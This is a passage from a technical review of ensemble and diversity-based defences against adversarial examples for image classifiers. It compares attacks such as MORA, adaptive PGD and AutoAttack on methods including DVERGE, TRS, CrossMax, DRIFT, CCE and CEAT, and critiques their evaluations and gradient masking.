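The 55.6% figure for eight members may be too high. Yu and colleagues also plot accuracy under several attacks for an eight-member DVERGE ensemble at this budget, as evidence that existing attacks overestimate its robustness. The plot's vertical axis runs from 40% to 56%, which would be a strange range if the strongest attack only reduced accuracy to 55.6%. Accuracy under MORA may be closer to 40%, at least for one way of combining the members.

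Even so, increasing DVERGE from three members to five clearly made it harder to attack. Yang and colleagues had found the same trend with PGD, so their finding wasn't just a result of using a weaker attack.

MORA also often converged in orders of magnitude fewer steps than competing attacks. This matters in practice because AutoAttack takes at least 4,900 iterations, each of which runs every member of the ensemble.

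### What is left at larger budgets

The accuracy of most of the ensembles fell to zero or close to it at a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The main exception was the eight-member DVERGE ensemble, which kept 16.94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.02 with averaged probabilities.

Some of DVERGE's robustness survives MORA, but only against small perturbations, where adversarial training does considerably better. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained ensembles kept 69% to 71% accuracy under white-box PGD at 0.01. MORA might lower those figures too, but it would have to lower the five-member ensemble's accuracy by about 30 points to match DVERGE's. DVERGE's remaining advantage is its higher clean accuracy.

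### Fooling a minority of the members

Diversity training is based partly on the idea that an attacker has to fool most of the members. Yang and colleagues' intuition was that a transfer attack succeeds only when several members predict the same wrong class. That is true of a majority vote with two classes, but when an ensemble averages its members' predictions, the result also depends on how confident the members are.

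Yu and colleagues counted how many members still gave the right answer when an attack fooled the ensemble. They attacked eight-member ADP, GAL and DVERGE ensembles, which averaged their members' logits, with up to 100 iterations of PGD or MORA. MORA could fool the ensemble while most members were still correct.

This is easy to picture with unbounded logits. With probabilities, it requires a larger contribution from the correct members, but ADP comes close to providing it. At ADP's theoretical optimum for three members, each member gives the true class a probability of 0.59, and each wrong class gets 0.14 from exactly one member.

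Suppose a perturbation makes one member assign probability 1 to a wrong class, and another member assigns that class 0.14. The wrong class then totals 1.14, while the true class totals 1.18, with 0.59 from each of the two unfooled members. If those two probabilities fall to 0.56, the true class totals 1.12 and the ensemble misclassifies the image, even though both members still rank the true class first. Keeping some probability on the wrong classes makes ADP's members diverse, but it also makes it easier for one confident member to outweigh the others.

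### Votes, probabilities and logits

Yu and colleagues tested each defence with all three rules for combining members. Voting was generally the weakest, followed by averaging probabilities and then averaging logits, which was the strongest. The eight-member DVERGE ensemble at 0.02 kept 23.31% accuracy with averaged logits, compared with 16.94% with averaged probabilities. Some ADP and GAL ensembles did not follow this order, but their accuracy was so close to zero that the differences mean little.

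The three members from the earlier example, with margins of 10, 6 and −5, show a possible reason for this order. A two-class vote switches to "dog" as soon as B's margin falls below zero, and the averaged probability switches just after that. When logits are averaged, the margins add up to 11, and reducing B's to zero leaves 5, so the ensemble still answers "cat" and the attacker has to cancel A's confidence as well.

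The same arithmetic can also let one fooled member outweigh the correct ones. If C's margin were −20, the total would be −4 and the ensemble would answer "dog", although A and B were both right. Devvrit and colleagues' ensemble had this problem. The best rule seems to depend on whether the correct or the fooled members are more confident, which an attacker can influence.

A vote has no gradient, so Yu and colleagues replaced it with the softmax of each member's logits divided by a temperature of 0.1. This multiplies the logits by ten, so a margin of 1 gives a probability of 0.99995. The softmax then closely approximates a vote, but it is almost flat, which would make an ordinary gradient attack difficult. Voting was still weakest against MORA, so its apparent strength under ordinary attacks would be a poor reason to choose it.

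*Synergy-of-Experts*, presented at the same conference in 2022, addresses a different weakness of voting, that a correct minority always loses. It trains ensemble members to specialise in different vulnerable areas and combines them so that one correct member can be enough. In its experiments, this method beat several other ensemble methods under both white-box and transfer attacks. But the combination rule also gives an attacker a new target, because the ensemble can err by relying on the wrong member.

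### DVERGE with adversarial training

MORA changed the picture much less when DVERGE's members also had adversarial training. At the customary budget of 0.03, the accuracies were:

| Members | 50-step PGD, Yang and colleagues | MORA, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44.1% | 42.7% |
| 5 | 42.2% | 40.8% |
| 8 | 40.8% | 39.4% |

Each result fell by 1.4 points, so ordinary PGD had been nearly adequate for these ensembles. A plausible reason is that adversarially trained members are less confident and have gradients that an attacker can use, which left MORA less to correct.

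The decline that Yang and colleagues found as these ensembles grew appears under the stronger attack as well as under PGD, so uneven attack quality now seems unlikely to explain it.

Plain adversarially trained ensembles had kept 48.2% to 48.9% accuracy under PGD. A fair ranking would need MORA results for them too, but their accuracy would have to drop by 5.5 to 9.5 points to match the combination's.

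### Later tests and explanations

Yu and colleagues released MORA's code and their trained models, and set up a public leaderboard for ensemble defences. The follow-up work has dealt mostly with the loss function. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies how rounding errors mislead attacks based on cross-entropy. Its co-authors, who include Jun Zhu, a co-author of ADP, accept that evaluations had overestimated ensemble defences such as ADP, GAL and DVERGE.

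Their remedy divides the logits by the gap between the two highest before calculating the cross-entropy. The attack treats the gap as a constant, so no gradient flows through it. For a two-class network with a gap of 20, the division raises the factor 1 − p from about 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.27 without changing the predicted class.

An earlier version of the loss always rescaled the gap to 1, while the 2025 version calculates the best value at every step. For a correctly classified image with two classes, the best value is about 1.28. Using 1 gives about 97% of the largest possible gradient, which may explain why the new version improved only slightly on the old one.

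Rescaling the loss can make an attack much stronger even on a single network. One published CIFAR-10 defence kept 79.1% accuracy at 8/255 under 100 steps of PGD with ordinary cross-entropy, but only 40.1% with the rescaled loss. AutoAttack reduced it to 39.8%. On most other networks, rescaling lowered accuracy by one to three points. These results support the explanation based on saturated probabilities, but because all the tests used single networks, they can't show how much of MORA's success on ensembles came from rescaling rather than reweighting.

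Another line of work counts the separate attacks needed to defeat a group of models. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) look for one perturbation that fools as many models as possible, remove the models it fools, and repeat with the rest until they have fooled a chosen share of the group. MORA also drops fooled members, but within a single search that produces one perturbation.

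In tests on MNIST, more attacks were needed to defeat groups of classifiers with varied architectures and training than groups that differed only in their random starting weights. Training 20 varied classifiers on labels from one shared teacher reduced the number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of them, although each classifier alone was about as easy to fool as before.

This count matters for a voting ensemble because the vote on an image is safe if no single perturbation of that image can fool half the members. But the search can miss a perturbation that fools many members at once, so a high count does not prove the vote is safe.

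DVERGE and TRS have also faced a new test without white-box access. *PubDef* (2023) considers an attacker who builds perturbations on publicly available models and transfers them to the target. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer |
|---|---|---|
| TRS | 90.7% | 30.1% |
| DVERGE | 88.6% | 33.4% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% |
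| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% |
| Frozen TRS | 86.1% | 49.9% |

Frozen TRS uses the TRS penalty to train one network to differ from a fixed set of public models. It did better than an ordinary TRS ensemble against this attacker, which makes sense because the attacks come from public models rather than the ensemble's own members. A single adversarially trained network outperformed every ensemble in the comparison, including those with adversarial training.

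TRS did slightly worse than DVERGE here, whereas *TRS* reported that it did much better under transfer attacks. Different surrogates may explain some of this, but the TRS ensembles themselves also varied widely between papers. Their clean accuracy was 86.7% in the original paper, about 70% in the MORA tests, 90.7% in *PubDef* and 94.4% in the *LOTOS* experiments, which used larger networks. The balance between TRS's penalties and ordinary accuracy seems hard to reproduce, so a poor result for a retrained TRS ensemble is weak evidence against the original one.

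## Diverse layers and filters inside one network (2024 to 2025)

The earlier ensembles combine several complete networks. Two newer designs are intended to create diversity inside one network. The first combines predictions from different layers of the network, and the second passes each image through one of several small filters before the network classifies it. Both also use randomness, so an attacker gets a different gradient each time for the same image. The randomness makes these defences hard to test, and one re-evaluation contained an error that made the attack look stronger than it was.

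### A prediction from every layer

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, change the input to a large image network, ResNet-152. They turn each CIFAR picture into four versions, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and enlarge them all to the same size. They also add random noise, shift the versions by up to three pixels and slightly vary their contrast and colour. The network classifies all four versions together. The idea comes from human vision, in which the eye moves constantly and sees an object at several levels of detail.

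They then attached a linear classifier to each layer and trained it to predict the class from that layer's activations alone. To test whether the layers share weaknesses, they attacked one layer's classifier at a time, at a budget of 8/255, and measured the accuracy of the others. They ran this test on a ResNet-152 without the four-resolution input.

Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer, but the attack mostly affected only nearby layers. The layers formed roughly three groups (early, middle and late), and attacks on one group generally didn't fool the others. When an attack made the final layer classify a picture of a dog as a car, most of the earlier layers' classifiers still labelled it a dog.

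Each of those attacks targeted a single layer. When attacks targeted the combined output of a similar network, averaging the layers' logits helped little. Accuracy fell to zero at a perturbation size of about 3/255, as it did for the final layer alone. With CrossMax, the researchers' own combination rule, some accuracy remained at 5/255.

### The CrossMax rule

CrossMax is meant to stop one overconfident member from deciding the result. It has three steps:

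1. Subtract each member's highest logit from all its logits, so that its preferred class scores 0 and the others score less.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any member now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median of the members' scores. The class with the highest median wins.

When the members are layers, which differ in accuracy, the last step uses a high-ranking score, such as the third-highest, instead of the median.

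In the earlier example of three ways to combine members, two members had logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", and the third had 0 and 9. Averaging the logits gave "dog". After CrossMax's first step, the scores for "cat" and "dog" are (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−9, 0). The second step changes nothing, because each class already has a top score of 0. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so CrossMax outputs "cat".

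### The claimed accuracies

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, at 8/255. These are their results without adversarial training, next to the best adversarially trained models on a public leaderboard:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-resolution network, final layer only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| All layers combined | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three checkpoints from one training run | 68.0% | 47.7% |
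| Three runs, all layers combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Best leaderboard model | 73.7% | 42.7% |

The full defence had a clean accuracy of 90.2% on CIFAR-10 and 67.7% on CIFAR-100. Light adversarial training raised its robust accuracy to 78.1% and 51.3%, which would have been a record on both datasets.

The result in the third row should have raised doubts. The three members of that ensemble are the same network, saved after each of the last three epochs of training. Such similar networks should share most of their adversarial examples, yet combining them with CrossMax raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by almost 27 points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan called this success somewhat surprising. An attack that worked poorly against CrossMax would also explain the gain.

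The headline figures are also higher than the accuracy AutoAttack recorded after its last attack, which was 68.75% on CIFAR-10 and 37.3% on CIFAR-100. The higher figures apparently come from feeding the attacked images back into the defence, where new random noise undid some of the successful attacks. The CIFAR-10 tests of the ResNet-152 used only 128 images, so sampling error alone could shift the 71.9% figure by about eight points either way.

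Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave two reasons to think the robustness was real. First, the defence kept much of its accuracy when they replaced the high-ranking score in CrossMax's last step with a plain average. Second, attacks on their network produced changes that made sense to people, and they hypothesised that a model whose adversarial examples look meaningful will also be robust. For example, with a very large budget of 128/255, an attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle.

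### How CrossMax can mislead an attack

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) attributed the results to severe gradient masking, caused by both the randomness and the way the defence combines its predictions. Their co-authors include Carlini and Tramèr, who had also worked on the 2020 attacks on ADP, ECOC and EMPIR.

Attackers usually deal with randomness in a defence by averaging the gradient over several random draws at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Fort and Lakshminarayanan used a version of AutoAttack that already does this, so randomness was probably not the only obstacle to the attack.

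CrossMax itself can mislead a gradient attack. For example, suppose three members favour "cat" over "dog" by margins of 2, 3 and 5. After the first step, all three score "cat" at 0 and "dog" at −2, −3 and −5. The second step subtracts the highest "dog" score, −2, from each "dog" score, which leaves 0, −1 and −3. The median for "dog" is therefore −1, and "cat", still at 0, wins by 1.

The 1 is the second member's margin minus the first's, 3 − 2. An attacker who follows the gradient will lower the second margin and raise the first, which makes the least confident member more certain of the right answer. When both margins reach 2.5, the difference is zero and the search can make no further progress, although no member is close to an error.

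Without the second step, "cat" would lead by 3, the median margin, and following the gradient would lower that margin. The rule gives the same answer with or without the second step whenever more than half the members rank the true class first, apart from exact ties. An attacker can therefore leave out the second step while searching for a perturbation, then test the perturbation on the full defence.

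An ablation by Fort and Lakshminarayanan fits this explanation. For an ensemble of ten ResNet-18s at 4/255, taking the median without either subtraction gave 4% robust accuracy. Adding the first subtraction left it at 4%, and adding both raised it to 22%. Some of that gain could be real, because the two rules can differ when fewer than half the members are right. But the second subtraction also gives the attacker misleading gradients.

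### An error in the attack

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues then used established adaptive attack techniques, including repeated rounds of PGD to refine the perturbation. In the first version of their paper, from November 2024, they reported that accuracy fell to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* why those figures were too low. Each round of PGD kept its changes within 8/255 of its starting image, but every round after the first started from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph, so the changes added up. When Fort ran the code, the largest pixel change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 30.5/255 after four. With the default of 20 rounds, it could reach 160/255. In one of the published attack's images, it was about 83/255, which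 is easily visible.

Fort found the error in December 2024, after failing to reproduce the attack with code that tracked the size of the perturbation. The attack's first author confirmed it by email, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later. The corrected version, from February 2025, reports 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

After the correction, the defence's accuracy under attack is far below the 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 that Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed. Oddly, the defence kept more accuracy on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset, so the corrected attack may still be missing adversarial examples there.

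Fort replied that the defence keeps meaningful robustness when the attack stays within the budget. In a preliminary test with his own adaptive attack, it kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. That test used a stronger model with all 54 layers of the ResNet-152, whereas the original attack had targeted a simpler demonstration version, so the 14% and 20% come from different attacks on different models. Both are upper bounds and less than half the 42.7% of the best adversarially trained model in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's comparison.

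Fort also questioned whether every successful attack should count as a failure. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images with a short list of classes to choose from. Most people agreed with the model's wrong answers, seeing a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. If a perturbation of 8/255 can change what people see, the original label may no longer be correct. But the test covered only two small, blurry pictures, and Fort reports no comparison with the unaltered versions. Other defences are tested on the same images with the same budget, so the argument doesn't explain why this one scores lower.

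### Filters trained to disagree

DRIFT (divergent response in filtered transformations; Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) is closer to GAL and TRS. It leaves an existing ImageNet classifier unchanged and trains four small filters to go in front of it. Each filter adds the output of a pair of convolutions to the image, so it can easily leave the image almost as it was. DRIFT picks one filter at random for each prediction.

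The training loss has four parts. The first is ordinary cross-entropy on clean images, averaged over the filters. The second makes the filters respond differently to changes in the pixels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{JS} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\cos^2\big(J_i(x)^\top v,\; J_j(x)^\top v\big)\Big]$$

Here J_i is the matrix of derivatives of filter i's output with respect to its input, and v is a random direction. The vector J_iᵀv is the change to the input that moves the filter's output most strongly along v. The loss is lowest when these vectors are perpendicular for every pair of filters.

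The third part does the same for the classifier's logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LVJP} = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\cos^2(g_i, g_j)\big], \qquad g_i = \nabla_x \big(w \cdot M(f_i(x))\big)$$

where f_i is filter i, w is a random set of weights for the logits, and g_i is the gradient of the weighted sum when the image passes through filter i. GAL compares only the gradients of the loss for the true class, whereas this term compares gradients for many combinations of classes. It also compares each filter with the unfiltered classifier.

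The fourth part is a limited form of adversarial training. It runs PGD on the classifier without any filter, then trains on the resulting images using the filter that performs worst on each batch. The filters therefore never train on perturbations computed through them.

Guesmi and Shafique support the design with a theorem that bounds how often an attack on one filter fools the others. The bound shrinks with the squared cosine between the filters' gradients. But the proof is only a sketch, and its first-order argument gives an effect proportional to the cosine, not its square. A cosine of 0.1 would then reduce transfer tenfold rather than a hundredfold. The sketch also assumes that the effect of curvature vanishes with the cosine, which the two-pixel example for GAL contradicts. The theorem doesn't cover attacks on several filters together.

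### Transfer between filters and adaptive attacks

Guesmi and Shafique measured transfer by running 40 steps of PGD through one filter, at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, and testing the resulting images on the other three. Their two adaptive attacks targeted the whole randomised defence. The first followed the true gradient, averaged over five random draws per step. The second also averaged over draws but ignored the filters when computing the gradient. This technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), replaces a problematic component with a simpler one in the gradient calculation only.

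| Classifier | Clean | Transfer between filters | PGD, true gradient | PGD, filters ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 84.7% | 57.7–65.6% | 53.8% | 60.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 81.0% | 42.5–64.2% | 50.4% | 53.7% |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 82.4% | 43.9–67.2% | 48.2% | 57.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 80.5% | 71.0–77.3% | 56.7% | 64.2% |

AutoAttack, adapted in the same two ways, gave similar accuracies, between 48.0% and 61.2%.

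The transfer results leave out the diagonal entries, which would show how well each filter withstands an attack on itself. Without them, high accuracy on the other filters could mean either that the filters have different weaknesses or that the attack was weak.

The missing entries matter even more for Inception-v3. An attack on the first filter left the other three with an average accuracy of 49.9%. The first filter's own accuracy should be no higher, so the average over all four would be at most 49.9%, slightly below the 50.4% that the defence kept under adaptive PGD. If the attack fooled the first filter every time, the average would be 37.4%. An attack that uses all four filters should clearly beat one that uses a single filter, so the adaptive attack was probably too weak.

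Guesmi and Shafique provide more direct evidence of this in their appendix. They attacked the ViT-B/16 version with more random draws per step:

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At the usual budget, increasing the draws from five to 20 lowered accuracy by 19 points, and accuracy was still falling at 20. The main results all use five draws. With four equally likely filters, five draws include every filter only 23% of the time, so most steps left out at least one.

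This also makes the ablation of DRIFT's losses harder to interpret. Without the two separation terms, ResNet-v2's accuracy under adaptive PGD was 3.7%. Adding the first term alone raised it to 39.8%, the second alone to 47.6%, and both to 53.8%. Separation may have made the filters' weaknesses more distinct, but it also makes an average over five draws noisier. Repeating the ablation with 20 draws would help distinguish the two effects.

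The remaining 38.6% may partly reflect genuine robustness, but it is well below the 59.6% that the best ImageNet model on the same leaderboard had reached against AutoAttack by 2024, at the same budget. The adversarially trained networks in Guesmi and Shafique's comparison scored much lower, at 3.1% to 24.6% under AutoAttack.

### A front end that hides the gradient

An earlier experiment shows how misleading such results can be. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a denoising network in front of an unchanged classifier. Like DRIFT's filters, the network consisted of convolutions with a connection that carried the input straight to the output. They trained it on adversarial examples for at most one epoch with a tiny learning rate, and nothing in the design looked likely to mask gradients.

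The researchers also built randomised ensembles of three such models, one of which handled each query. These are their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 at 8/255:

| Model | Clean | PGD | Square Attack | PGD, front end ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | not applicable |
| One network with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Three networks, random choice | 92% | 2% | 76% | not applicable |
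| Three with front ends, random choice | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stopped PGD, and random selection stopped Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Square Attack makes a random change and keeps it if the classifier's output gets worse. If a different network handles the next query, the difference in output could come from the change or from the switch of network, and the attack has no way to separate the two. Combining the front end with random selection stopped both attacks, even though the ensemble had almost no real robustness.

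AutoAttack doesn't test this combination well. Its standard version includes Square Attack but doesn't average gradients over random draws, while its version for randomised models averages over 20 draws but omits Square Attack. Boytsov and colleagues ran the averaged attack followed by Square Attack, and the last ensemble in the table still kept 70%.

The gap was widest when they first trained the classifiers adversarially at a small budget of 2/255. The randomised ensemble then had 94.4% clean accuracy and 90.8% accuracy under the extended AutoAttack. When they instead computed the attack on the classifiers without their front ends and transferred the images, accuracy fell to 18.2%.

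The front end changed the image very little, and this is why ignoring it worked. A function of one variable shows how a small change can hide so much. Let

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(200x)$$

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(200x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope, 1 + 2cos(200x), swings between −1 and 3. The slope has the wrong sign at a third of all points, so an attacker who follows it will often move backwards. Replacing f(x) with x fixes the problem by giving a slope of 1 everywhere. Boytsov and colleagues didn't establish that their front end behaves this way, but they did rule out simple numerical faults.

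Randomness alone didn't protect against AutoAttack. The team built a randomised ensemble from three different architectures, adversarially trained at 2/255 and without front ends. Ordinary PGD, which doesn't average gradients, left the ensemble with 64% accuracy, although its members averaged only 30% when attacked separately. AutoAttack, which does average them, reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 29%. Ordinary PGD had worked well on three networks of the same architecture, so averaging seems to matter more when the members differ, as DRIFT's filters are trained to do.

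### Testing a design like DRIFT

Attacks that ignored the filters broke Boytsov and colleagues' front end but not DRIFT. Against DRIFT, they did less damage than attacks that used the true gradient. But this is weak evidence that DRIFT is robust, because its training specifically targets attacks computed without the filters.

Guesmi and Shafique also checked for gradient masking by comparing computed gradients with measured changes in the loss along random directions. They reported typical mismatches of 0.005 to 0.008 and considered these small. However, the computed gradient had a typical length of 1.67 and an ImageNet picture has about 150,000 pixel values, so the slope along a random direction should be only about 0.004. The mismatch was therefore as large as the slope. The computed gradients also ignored the filters, which may explain the mismatch.

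Their plot of the loss surface looks smooth but covers only a tiny region. The image moves by up to 3/255 in total length along each of two random directions, so a typical pixel changes by about 0.00003, roughly 500 times less than the attack budget allows. A surface that is smooth at that scale can still mislead an attack that moves much further.

A stronger test of DRIFT would start by removing the randomness. DRIFT has only four filters, so an attacker can compute all four gradients at every step and combine them exactly, which takes fewer calculations than five random draws. The attack should run until extra steps and restarts stop lowering accuracy. It should also try different weights for the filters, since MORA showed that equal weights can waste most of the search.

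The test should include attacks that don't depend on the filters' gradients. Square Attack would need the average output of all four filters for each query, so that its score changes only when the image does. Guesmi and Shafique ran Square Attack only for an attacker unaware of the defence. The test should also include attacks transferred from each filter and from the classifier alone, with the most damaging result kept for each image.

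The scoring program should run each finished image through all four filters to get the defence's exact average accuracy, without the random variation that affected Fort and Lakshminarayanan's headline figures. It should also compare each finished image with the original photograph, which would have caught the error in the first version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*.

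## Diversity added to adversarially trained members

Most of the diverse ensembles described so far had members that an attacker with their weights could easily fool individually. Adversarial training makes each member harder to fool, and several teams have tested whether also training the members to differ improves the defence further.

The right baseline is a plain ensemble with the same number and type of adversarially trained members, since averaging robust networks already helps a little. DVERGE combined with adversarial training did worse than this baseline under white-box PGD at the usual budget. Newer methods beat their baselines, mostly by one to three points.

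### Secure and insecure sets

*Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2021) divides the perturbations within the budget into those that leave a member's prediction correct (its secure set) and those that don't (its insecure set). If a perturbation fools neither of two members, it can't fool an ensemble that averages their probabilities. If it fools only one, the outcome depends on which member is more confident.

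Their training method, the crossing collaborative ensemble (CCE), makes a separate adversarial example x_i against each member i. Member n then minimises

$$\ell(f_n(x)) + \ell(f_n(x_n)) + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq n}\Big[p\,\ell(f_n(x_i)) - (1-p)\,H(f_n(x_i))\Big]$$

where ℓ is the cross-entropy for the true class, H is the entropy of the prediction, and p is the probability that member n gives the true class on x_i. The second term is ordinary adversarial training. The sum covers examples made against the other members. If member n already recognises such an example, training makes it more certain. If it doesn't, training flattens its prediction, so that it interferes less with member i, which is learning to classify that example correctly.

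For example, suppose member 1 gives a perturbed cat probabilities of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". If member 2 gives 0.1 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog", the averages are 0.35 and 0.65, and the ensemble predicts "dog". If member 2 instead spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, the averages are 0.35 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog", and the ensemble predicts "cat".

Bui and colleagues attacked the combined output on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The ensembles in this table have three members:

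| Training | ResNets, clean | ResNets, 250-step PGD | ResNets, AutoAttack | Small networks, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 83.9% | 41.4% | 16.1% | 25.1% |
| Plain robust ensemble | 86.1% | 43.8% | 18.4% | 25.5% |
| ADP with adversarial training | 86.2% | 45.1% | 17.6% | 28.1% |
| CCE | 84.9% | 48.6% | 20.8% | 31.9% |

Under AutoAttack, CCE beat the plain ensemble by 2.4 points with ResNets and 6.4 points with small convolutional networks. These tests used 1,000 images, so the 2.4-point gain amounts to only 24 images. On CIFAR-100, at the smaller budget of 0.01, CCE raised accuracy from 15.8% to 25.9%.

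The ResNets' accuracy fell from 48.6% under PGD to 20.8% under AutoAttack, an unusually large drop for adversarially trained networks. The training settings may explain it. The ResNets were trained against ten steps of PGD, each a tenth of the budget, the same short attack that had made ADP look robust. The small networks were trained against steps of 2/255, large enough to cross the permitted range, and had higher accuracy under AutoAttack despite their lower clean accuracy.

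Bui and colleagues also argued that Tramèr and colleagues had tested ADP unfairly by starting the Brendel–Bethge attack from heavily perturbed images. When Bui and colleagues ran this attack on CCE with ResNets, accuracy was 44.2% if the starting images were perturbed by up to 8/255 and 7.1% if the limit was 16/255. But starting from heavily perturbed images doesn't make an attack unfair, because only the finished image has to stay within the perturbation budget.

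### More transfer, more robustness

A test with two members shows where CCE's gain came from. The attack was 20-step PGD on the combined output, except in the last row, where it targeted only the first member.

| Result | ADP with adversarial training | CCE without the sum | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble correct | 42.9% | 43.3% | 45.5% |
| Both members correct | 25.7% | 36.1% | 39.9% |
| Only one member correct | 24.8% | 13.7% | 10.7% |
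| Both members wrong | 49.5% | 50.3% | 49.5% |
| First member correct when attacked alone | 31.0% | 40.3% | 41.7% |

CCE's members agreed with each other more than ADP's did, and adversarial examples transferred between them more easily. CCE was still more robust because its individual members were stronger. Interaction between the members added 2.2 points (the difference between the last two columns) and hardly changed how often both were wrong.

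Bui and colleagues concluded that an ensemble can't withstand white-box attacks unless its members can withstand attacks aimed directly at them. The linear model of averaging supports this conclusion, because in that model diversity only multiplies the perturbation that a single member can withstand.

A second version of CCE drops the term that makes members more certain and strengthens the one that flattens predictions. It raised the three-ResNet ensemble's clean accuracy to 91.6% and made adversarial examples detectable by their flat predictions. But the detection tests used only standard attacks, and Zhang and colleagues had defeated a similar check on ECOC by searching for adversarial examples that the model misclassified with high confidence.

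### A theorem about similar images

*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) proves that two networks can do better than one. Adversarial training flattens the loss surface, which makes it harder for a network to separate two similar images from different classes, which the paper calls an ambiguous pair.

According to the theorem, two networks have a lower expected error on ambiguous pairs than one network does. The result covers both averaging the two networks' probabilities and taking the higher probability for each class. The proof assumes that the networks are fully connected, that their loss has limited curvature, that a matrix built from their weights and activation slopes is bounded, and that each network performs acceptably on the ambiguous pairs.

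Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 for a cat and 0.55 for a similar-looking dog, so it gets the dog wrong. Another gives 0.45 and 0.10, so it gets the cat wrong. Averaging gives 0.675 for the cat and 0.325 for the dog, so the ensemble gets both right. If the second network had also given the dog a "cat" probability above 0.5, averaging would not have corrected the first network's error.

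The theorem does not prove that diversity training makes an ensemble robust. It counts errors on a fixed set of images, with no attacker searching for a worse perturbation. It compares two networks with one, so the ensemble also has twice the capacity, and the theorem does not quantify the improvement.

The accompanying method, interactive global adversarial training (iGAT), attacks the whole ensemble and uses a probabilistic rule to distribute the resulting examples among the members. It also adds a penalty that targets the members' worst weaknesses. Deng and Mu added iGAT to four existing ensemble defences and reported improvements of up to 17% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, under both white-box and black-box attacks. These improvements are relative to the same defences without iGAT, not to a plain robust ensemble.

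*On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) later reported a very different result for an ensemble of eight ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10 with ADP and iGAT. This ensemble kept 12.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.03, while one trained with ADP and ordinary adversarial training kept 42.2%. Even one-step FGSM reduced the iGAT ensemble to 20.0%, so training may have failed in this reproduction. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 would help to settle the question, but the comparison doesn't include it.

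### Giving disputed images more weight

*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), which trains each member with more weight on images that the other members disagree about. It does this because, in an ensemble of three, member a often decides the result when members b and c disagree.

The training images are adversarial examples made against the whole ensemble. If x̃ is the perturbed version of x, member a's loss includes the penalty

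$$e^{\mu |h_b(\tilde x) - h_c(\tilde x)|}\; |f_a(\tilde x) - f_a(x)|^2$$

where h_b and h_c are the probabilities that the other two members give the true class. The penalty is low when member a gives similar predictions for the two versions. With μ = 5, its weight is 1 if b and c agree exactly and about 55 if their probabilities differ by 0.8. A similar penalty on clean images protects clean accuracy.

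Unlike GAL, CEAT does not push the members apart. An ensemble of three ResNet-20s trained with CEAT on CIFAR-10 had 85.7% clean accuracy and 51.8% accuracy under white-box AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 0.031. FASTEN, the best earlier ensemble defence in the comparison, had 47.7% accuracy under the same attack.

Li and colleagues give results for the plain robust ensemble under PGD and MIM but not under AutoAttack. These are the 20-step PGD results:

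| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robust ensemble | 85.5% | 56.4% |
| Prediction penalty, all images weighted equally | 83.1% | 59.7% |
| Prediction penalty, weighted by disagreement | 84.0% | 60.5% |
| Full CEAT | 85.7% | 59.3% |

CEAT gained 2.9 points over the plain ensemble, but weighting by disagreement accounts for less than one point. Most of the gain came from the prediction penalty, which could also be used with a single network.

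The plain ensemble also scored higher against PGD (56.4%) than every earlier diversity method in the main comparison. FASTEN scored 51.4%, DVERGE 48.7%, ADP 46.0%, TRS 45.7% and GAL 42.6%. Some of these methods used a different optimiser and training schedule, so their diversity terms may not explain the whole gap.

The 2.9-point gain may shrink under a stronger attack. Increasing μ improved accuracy under PGD and MIM but slightly reduced it under Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack.

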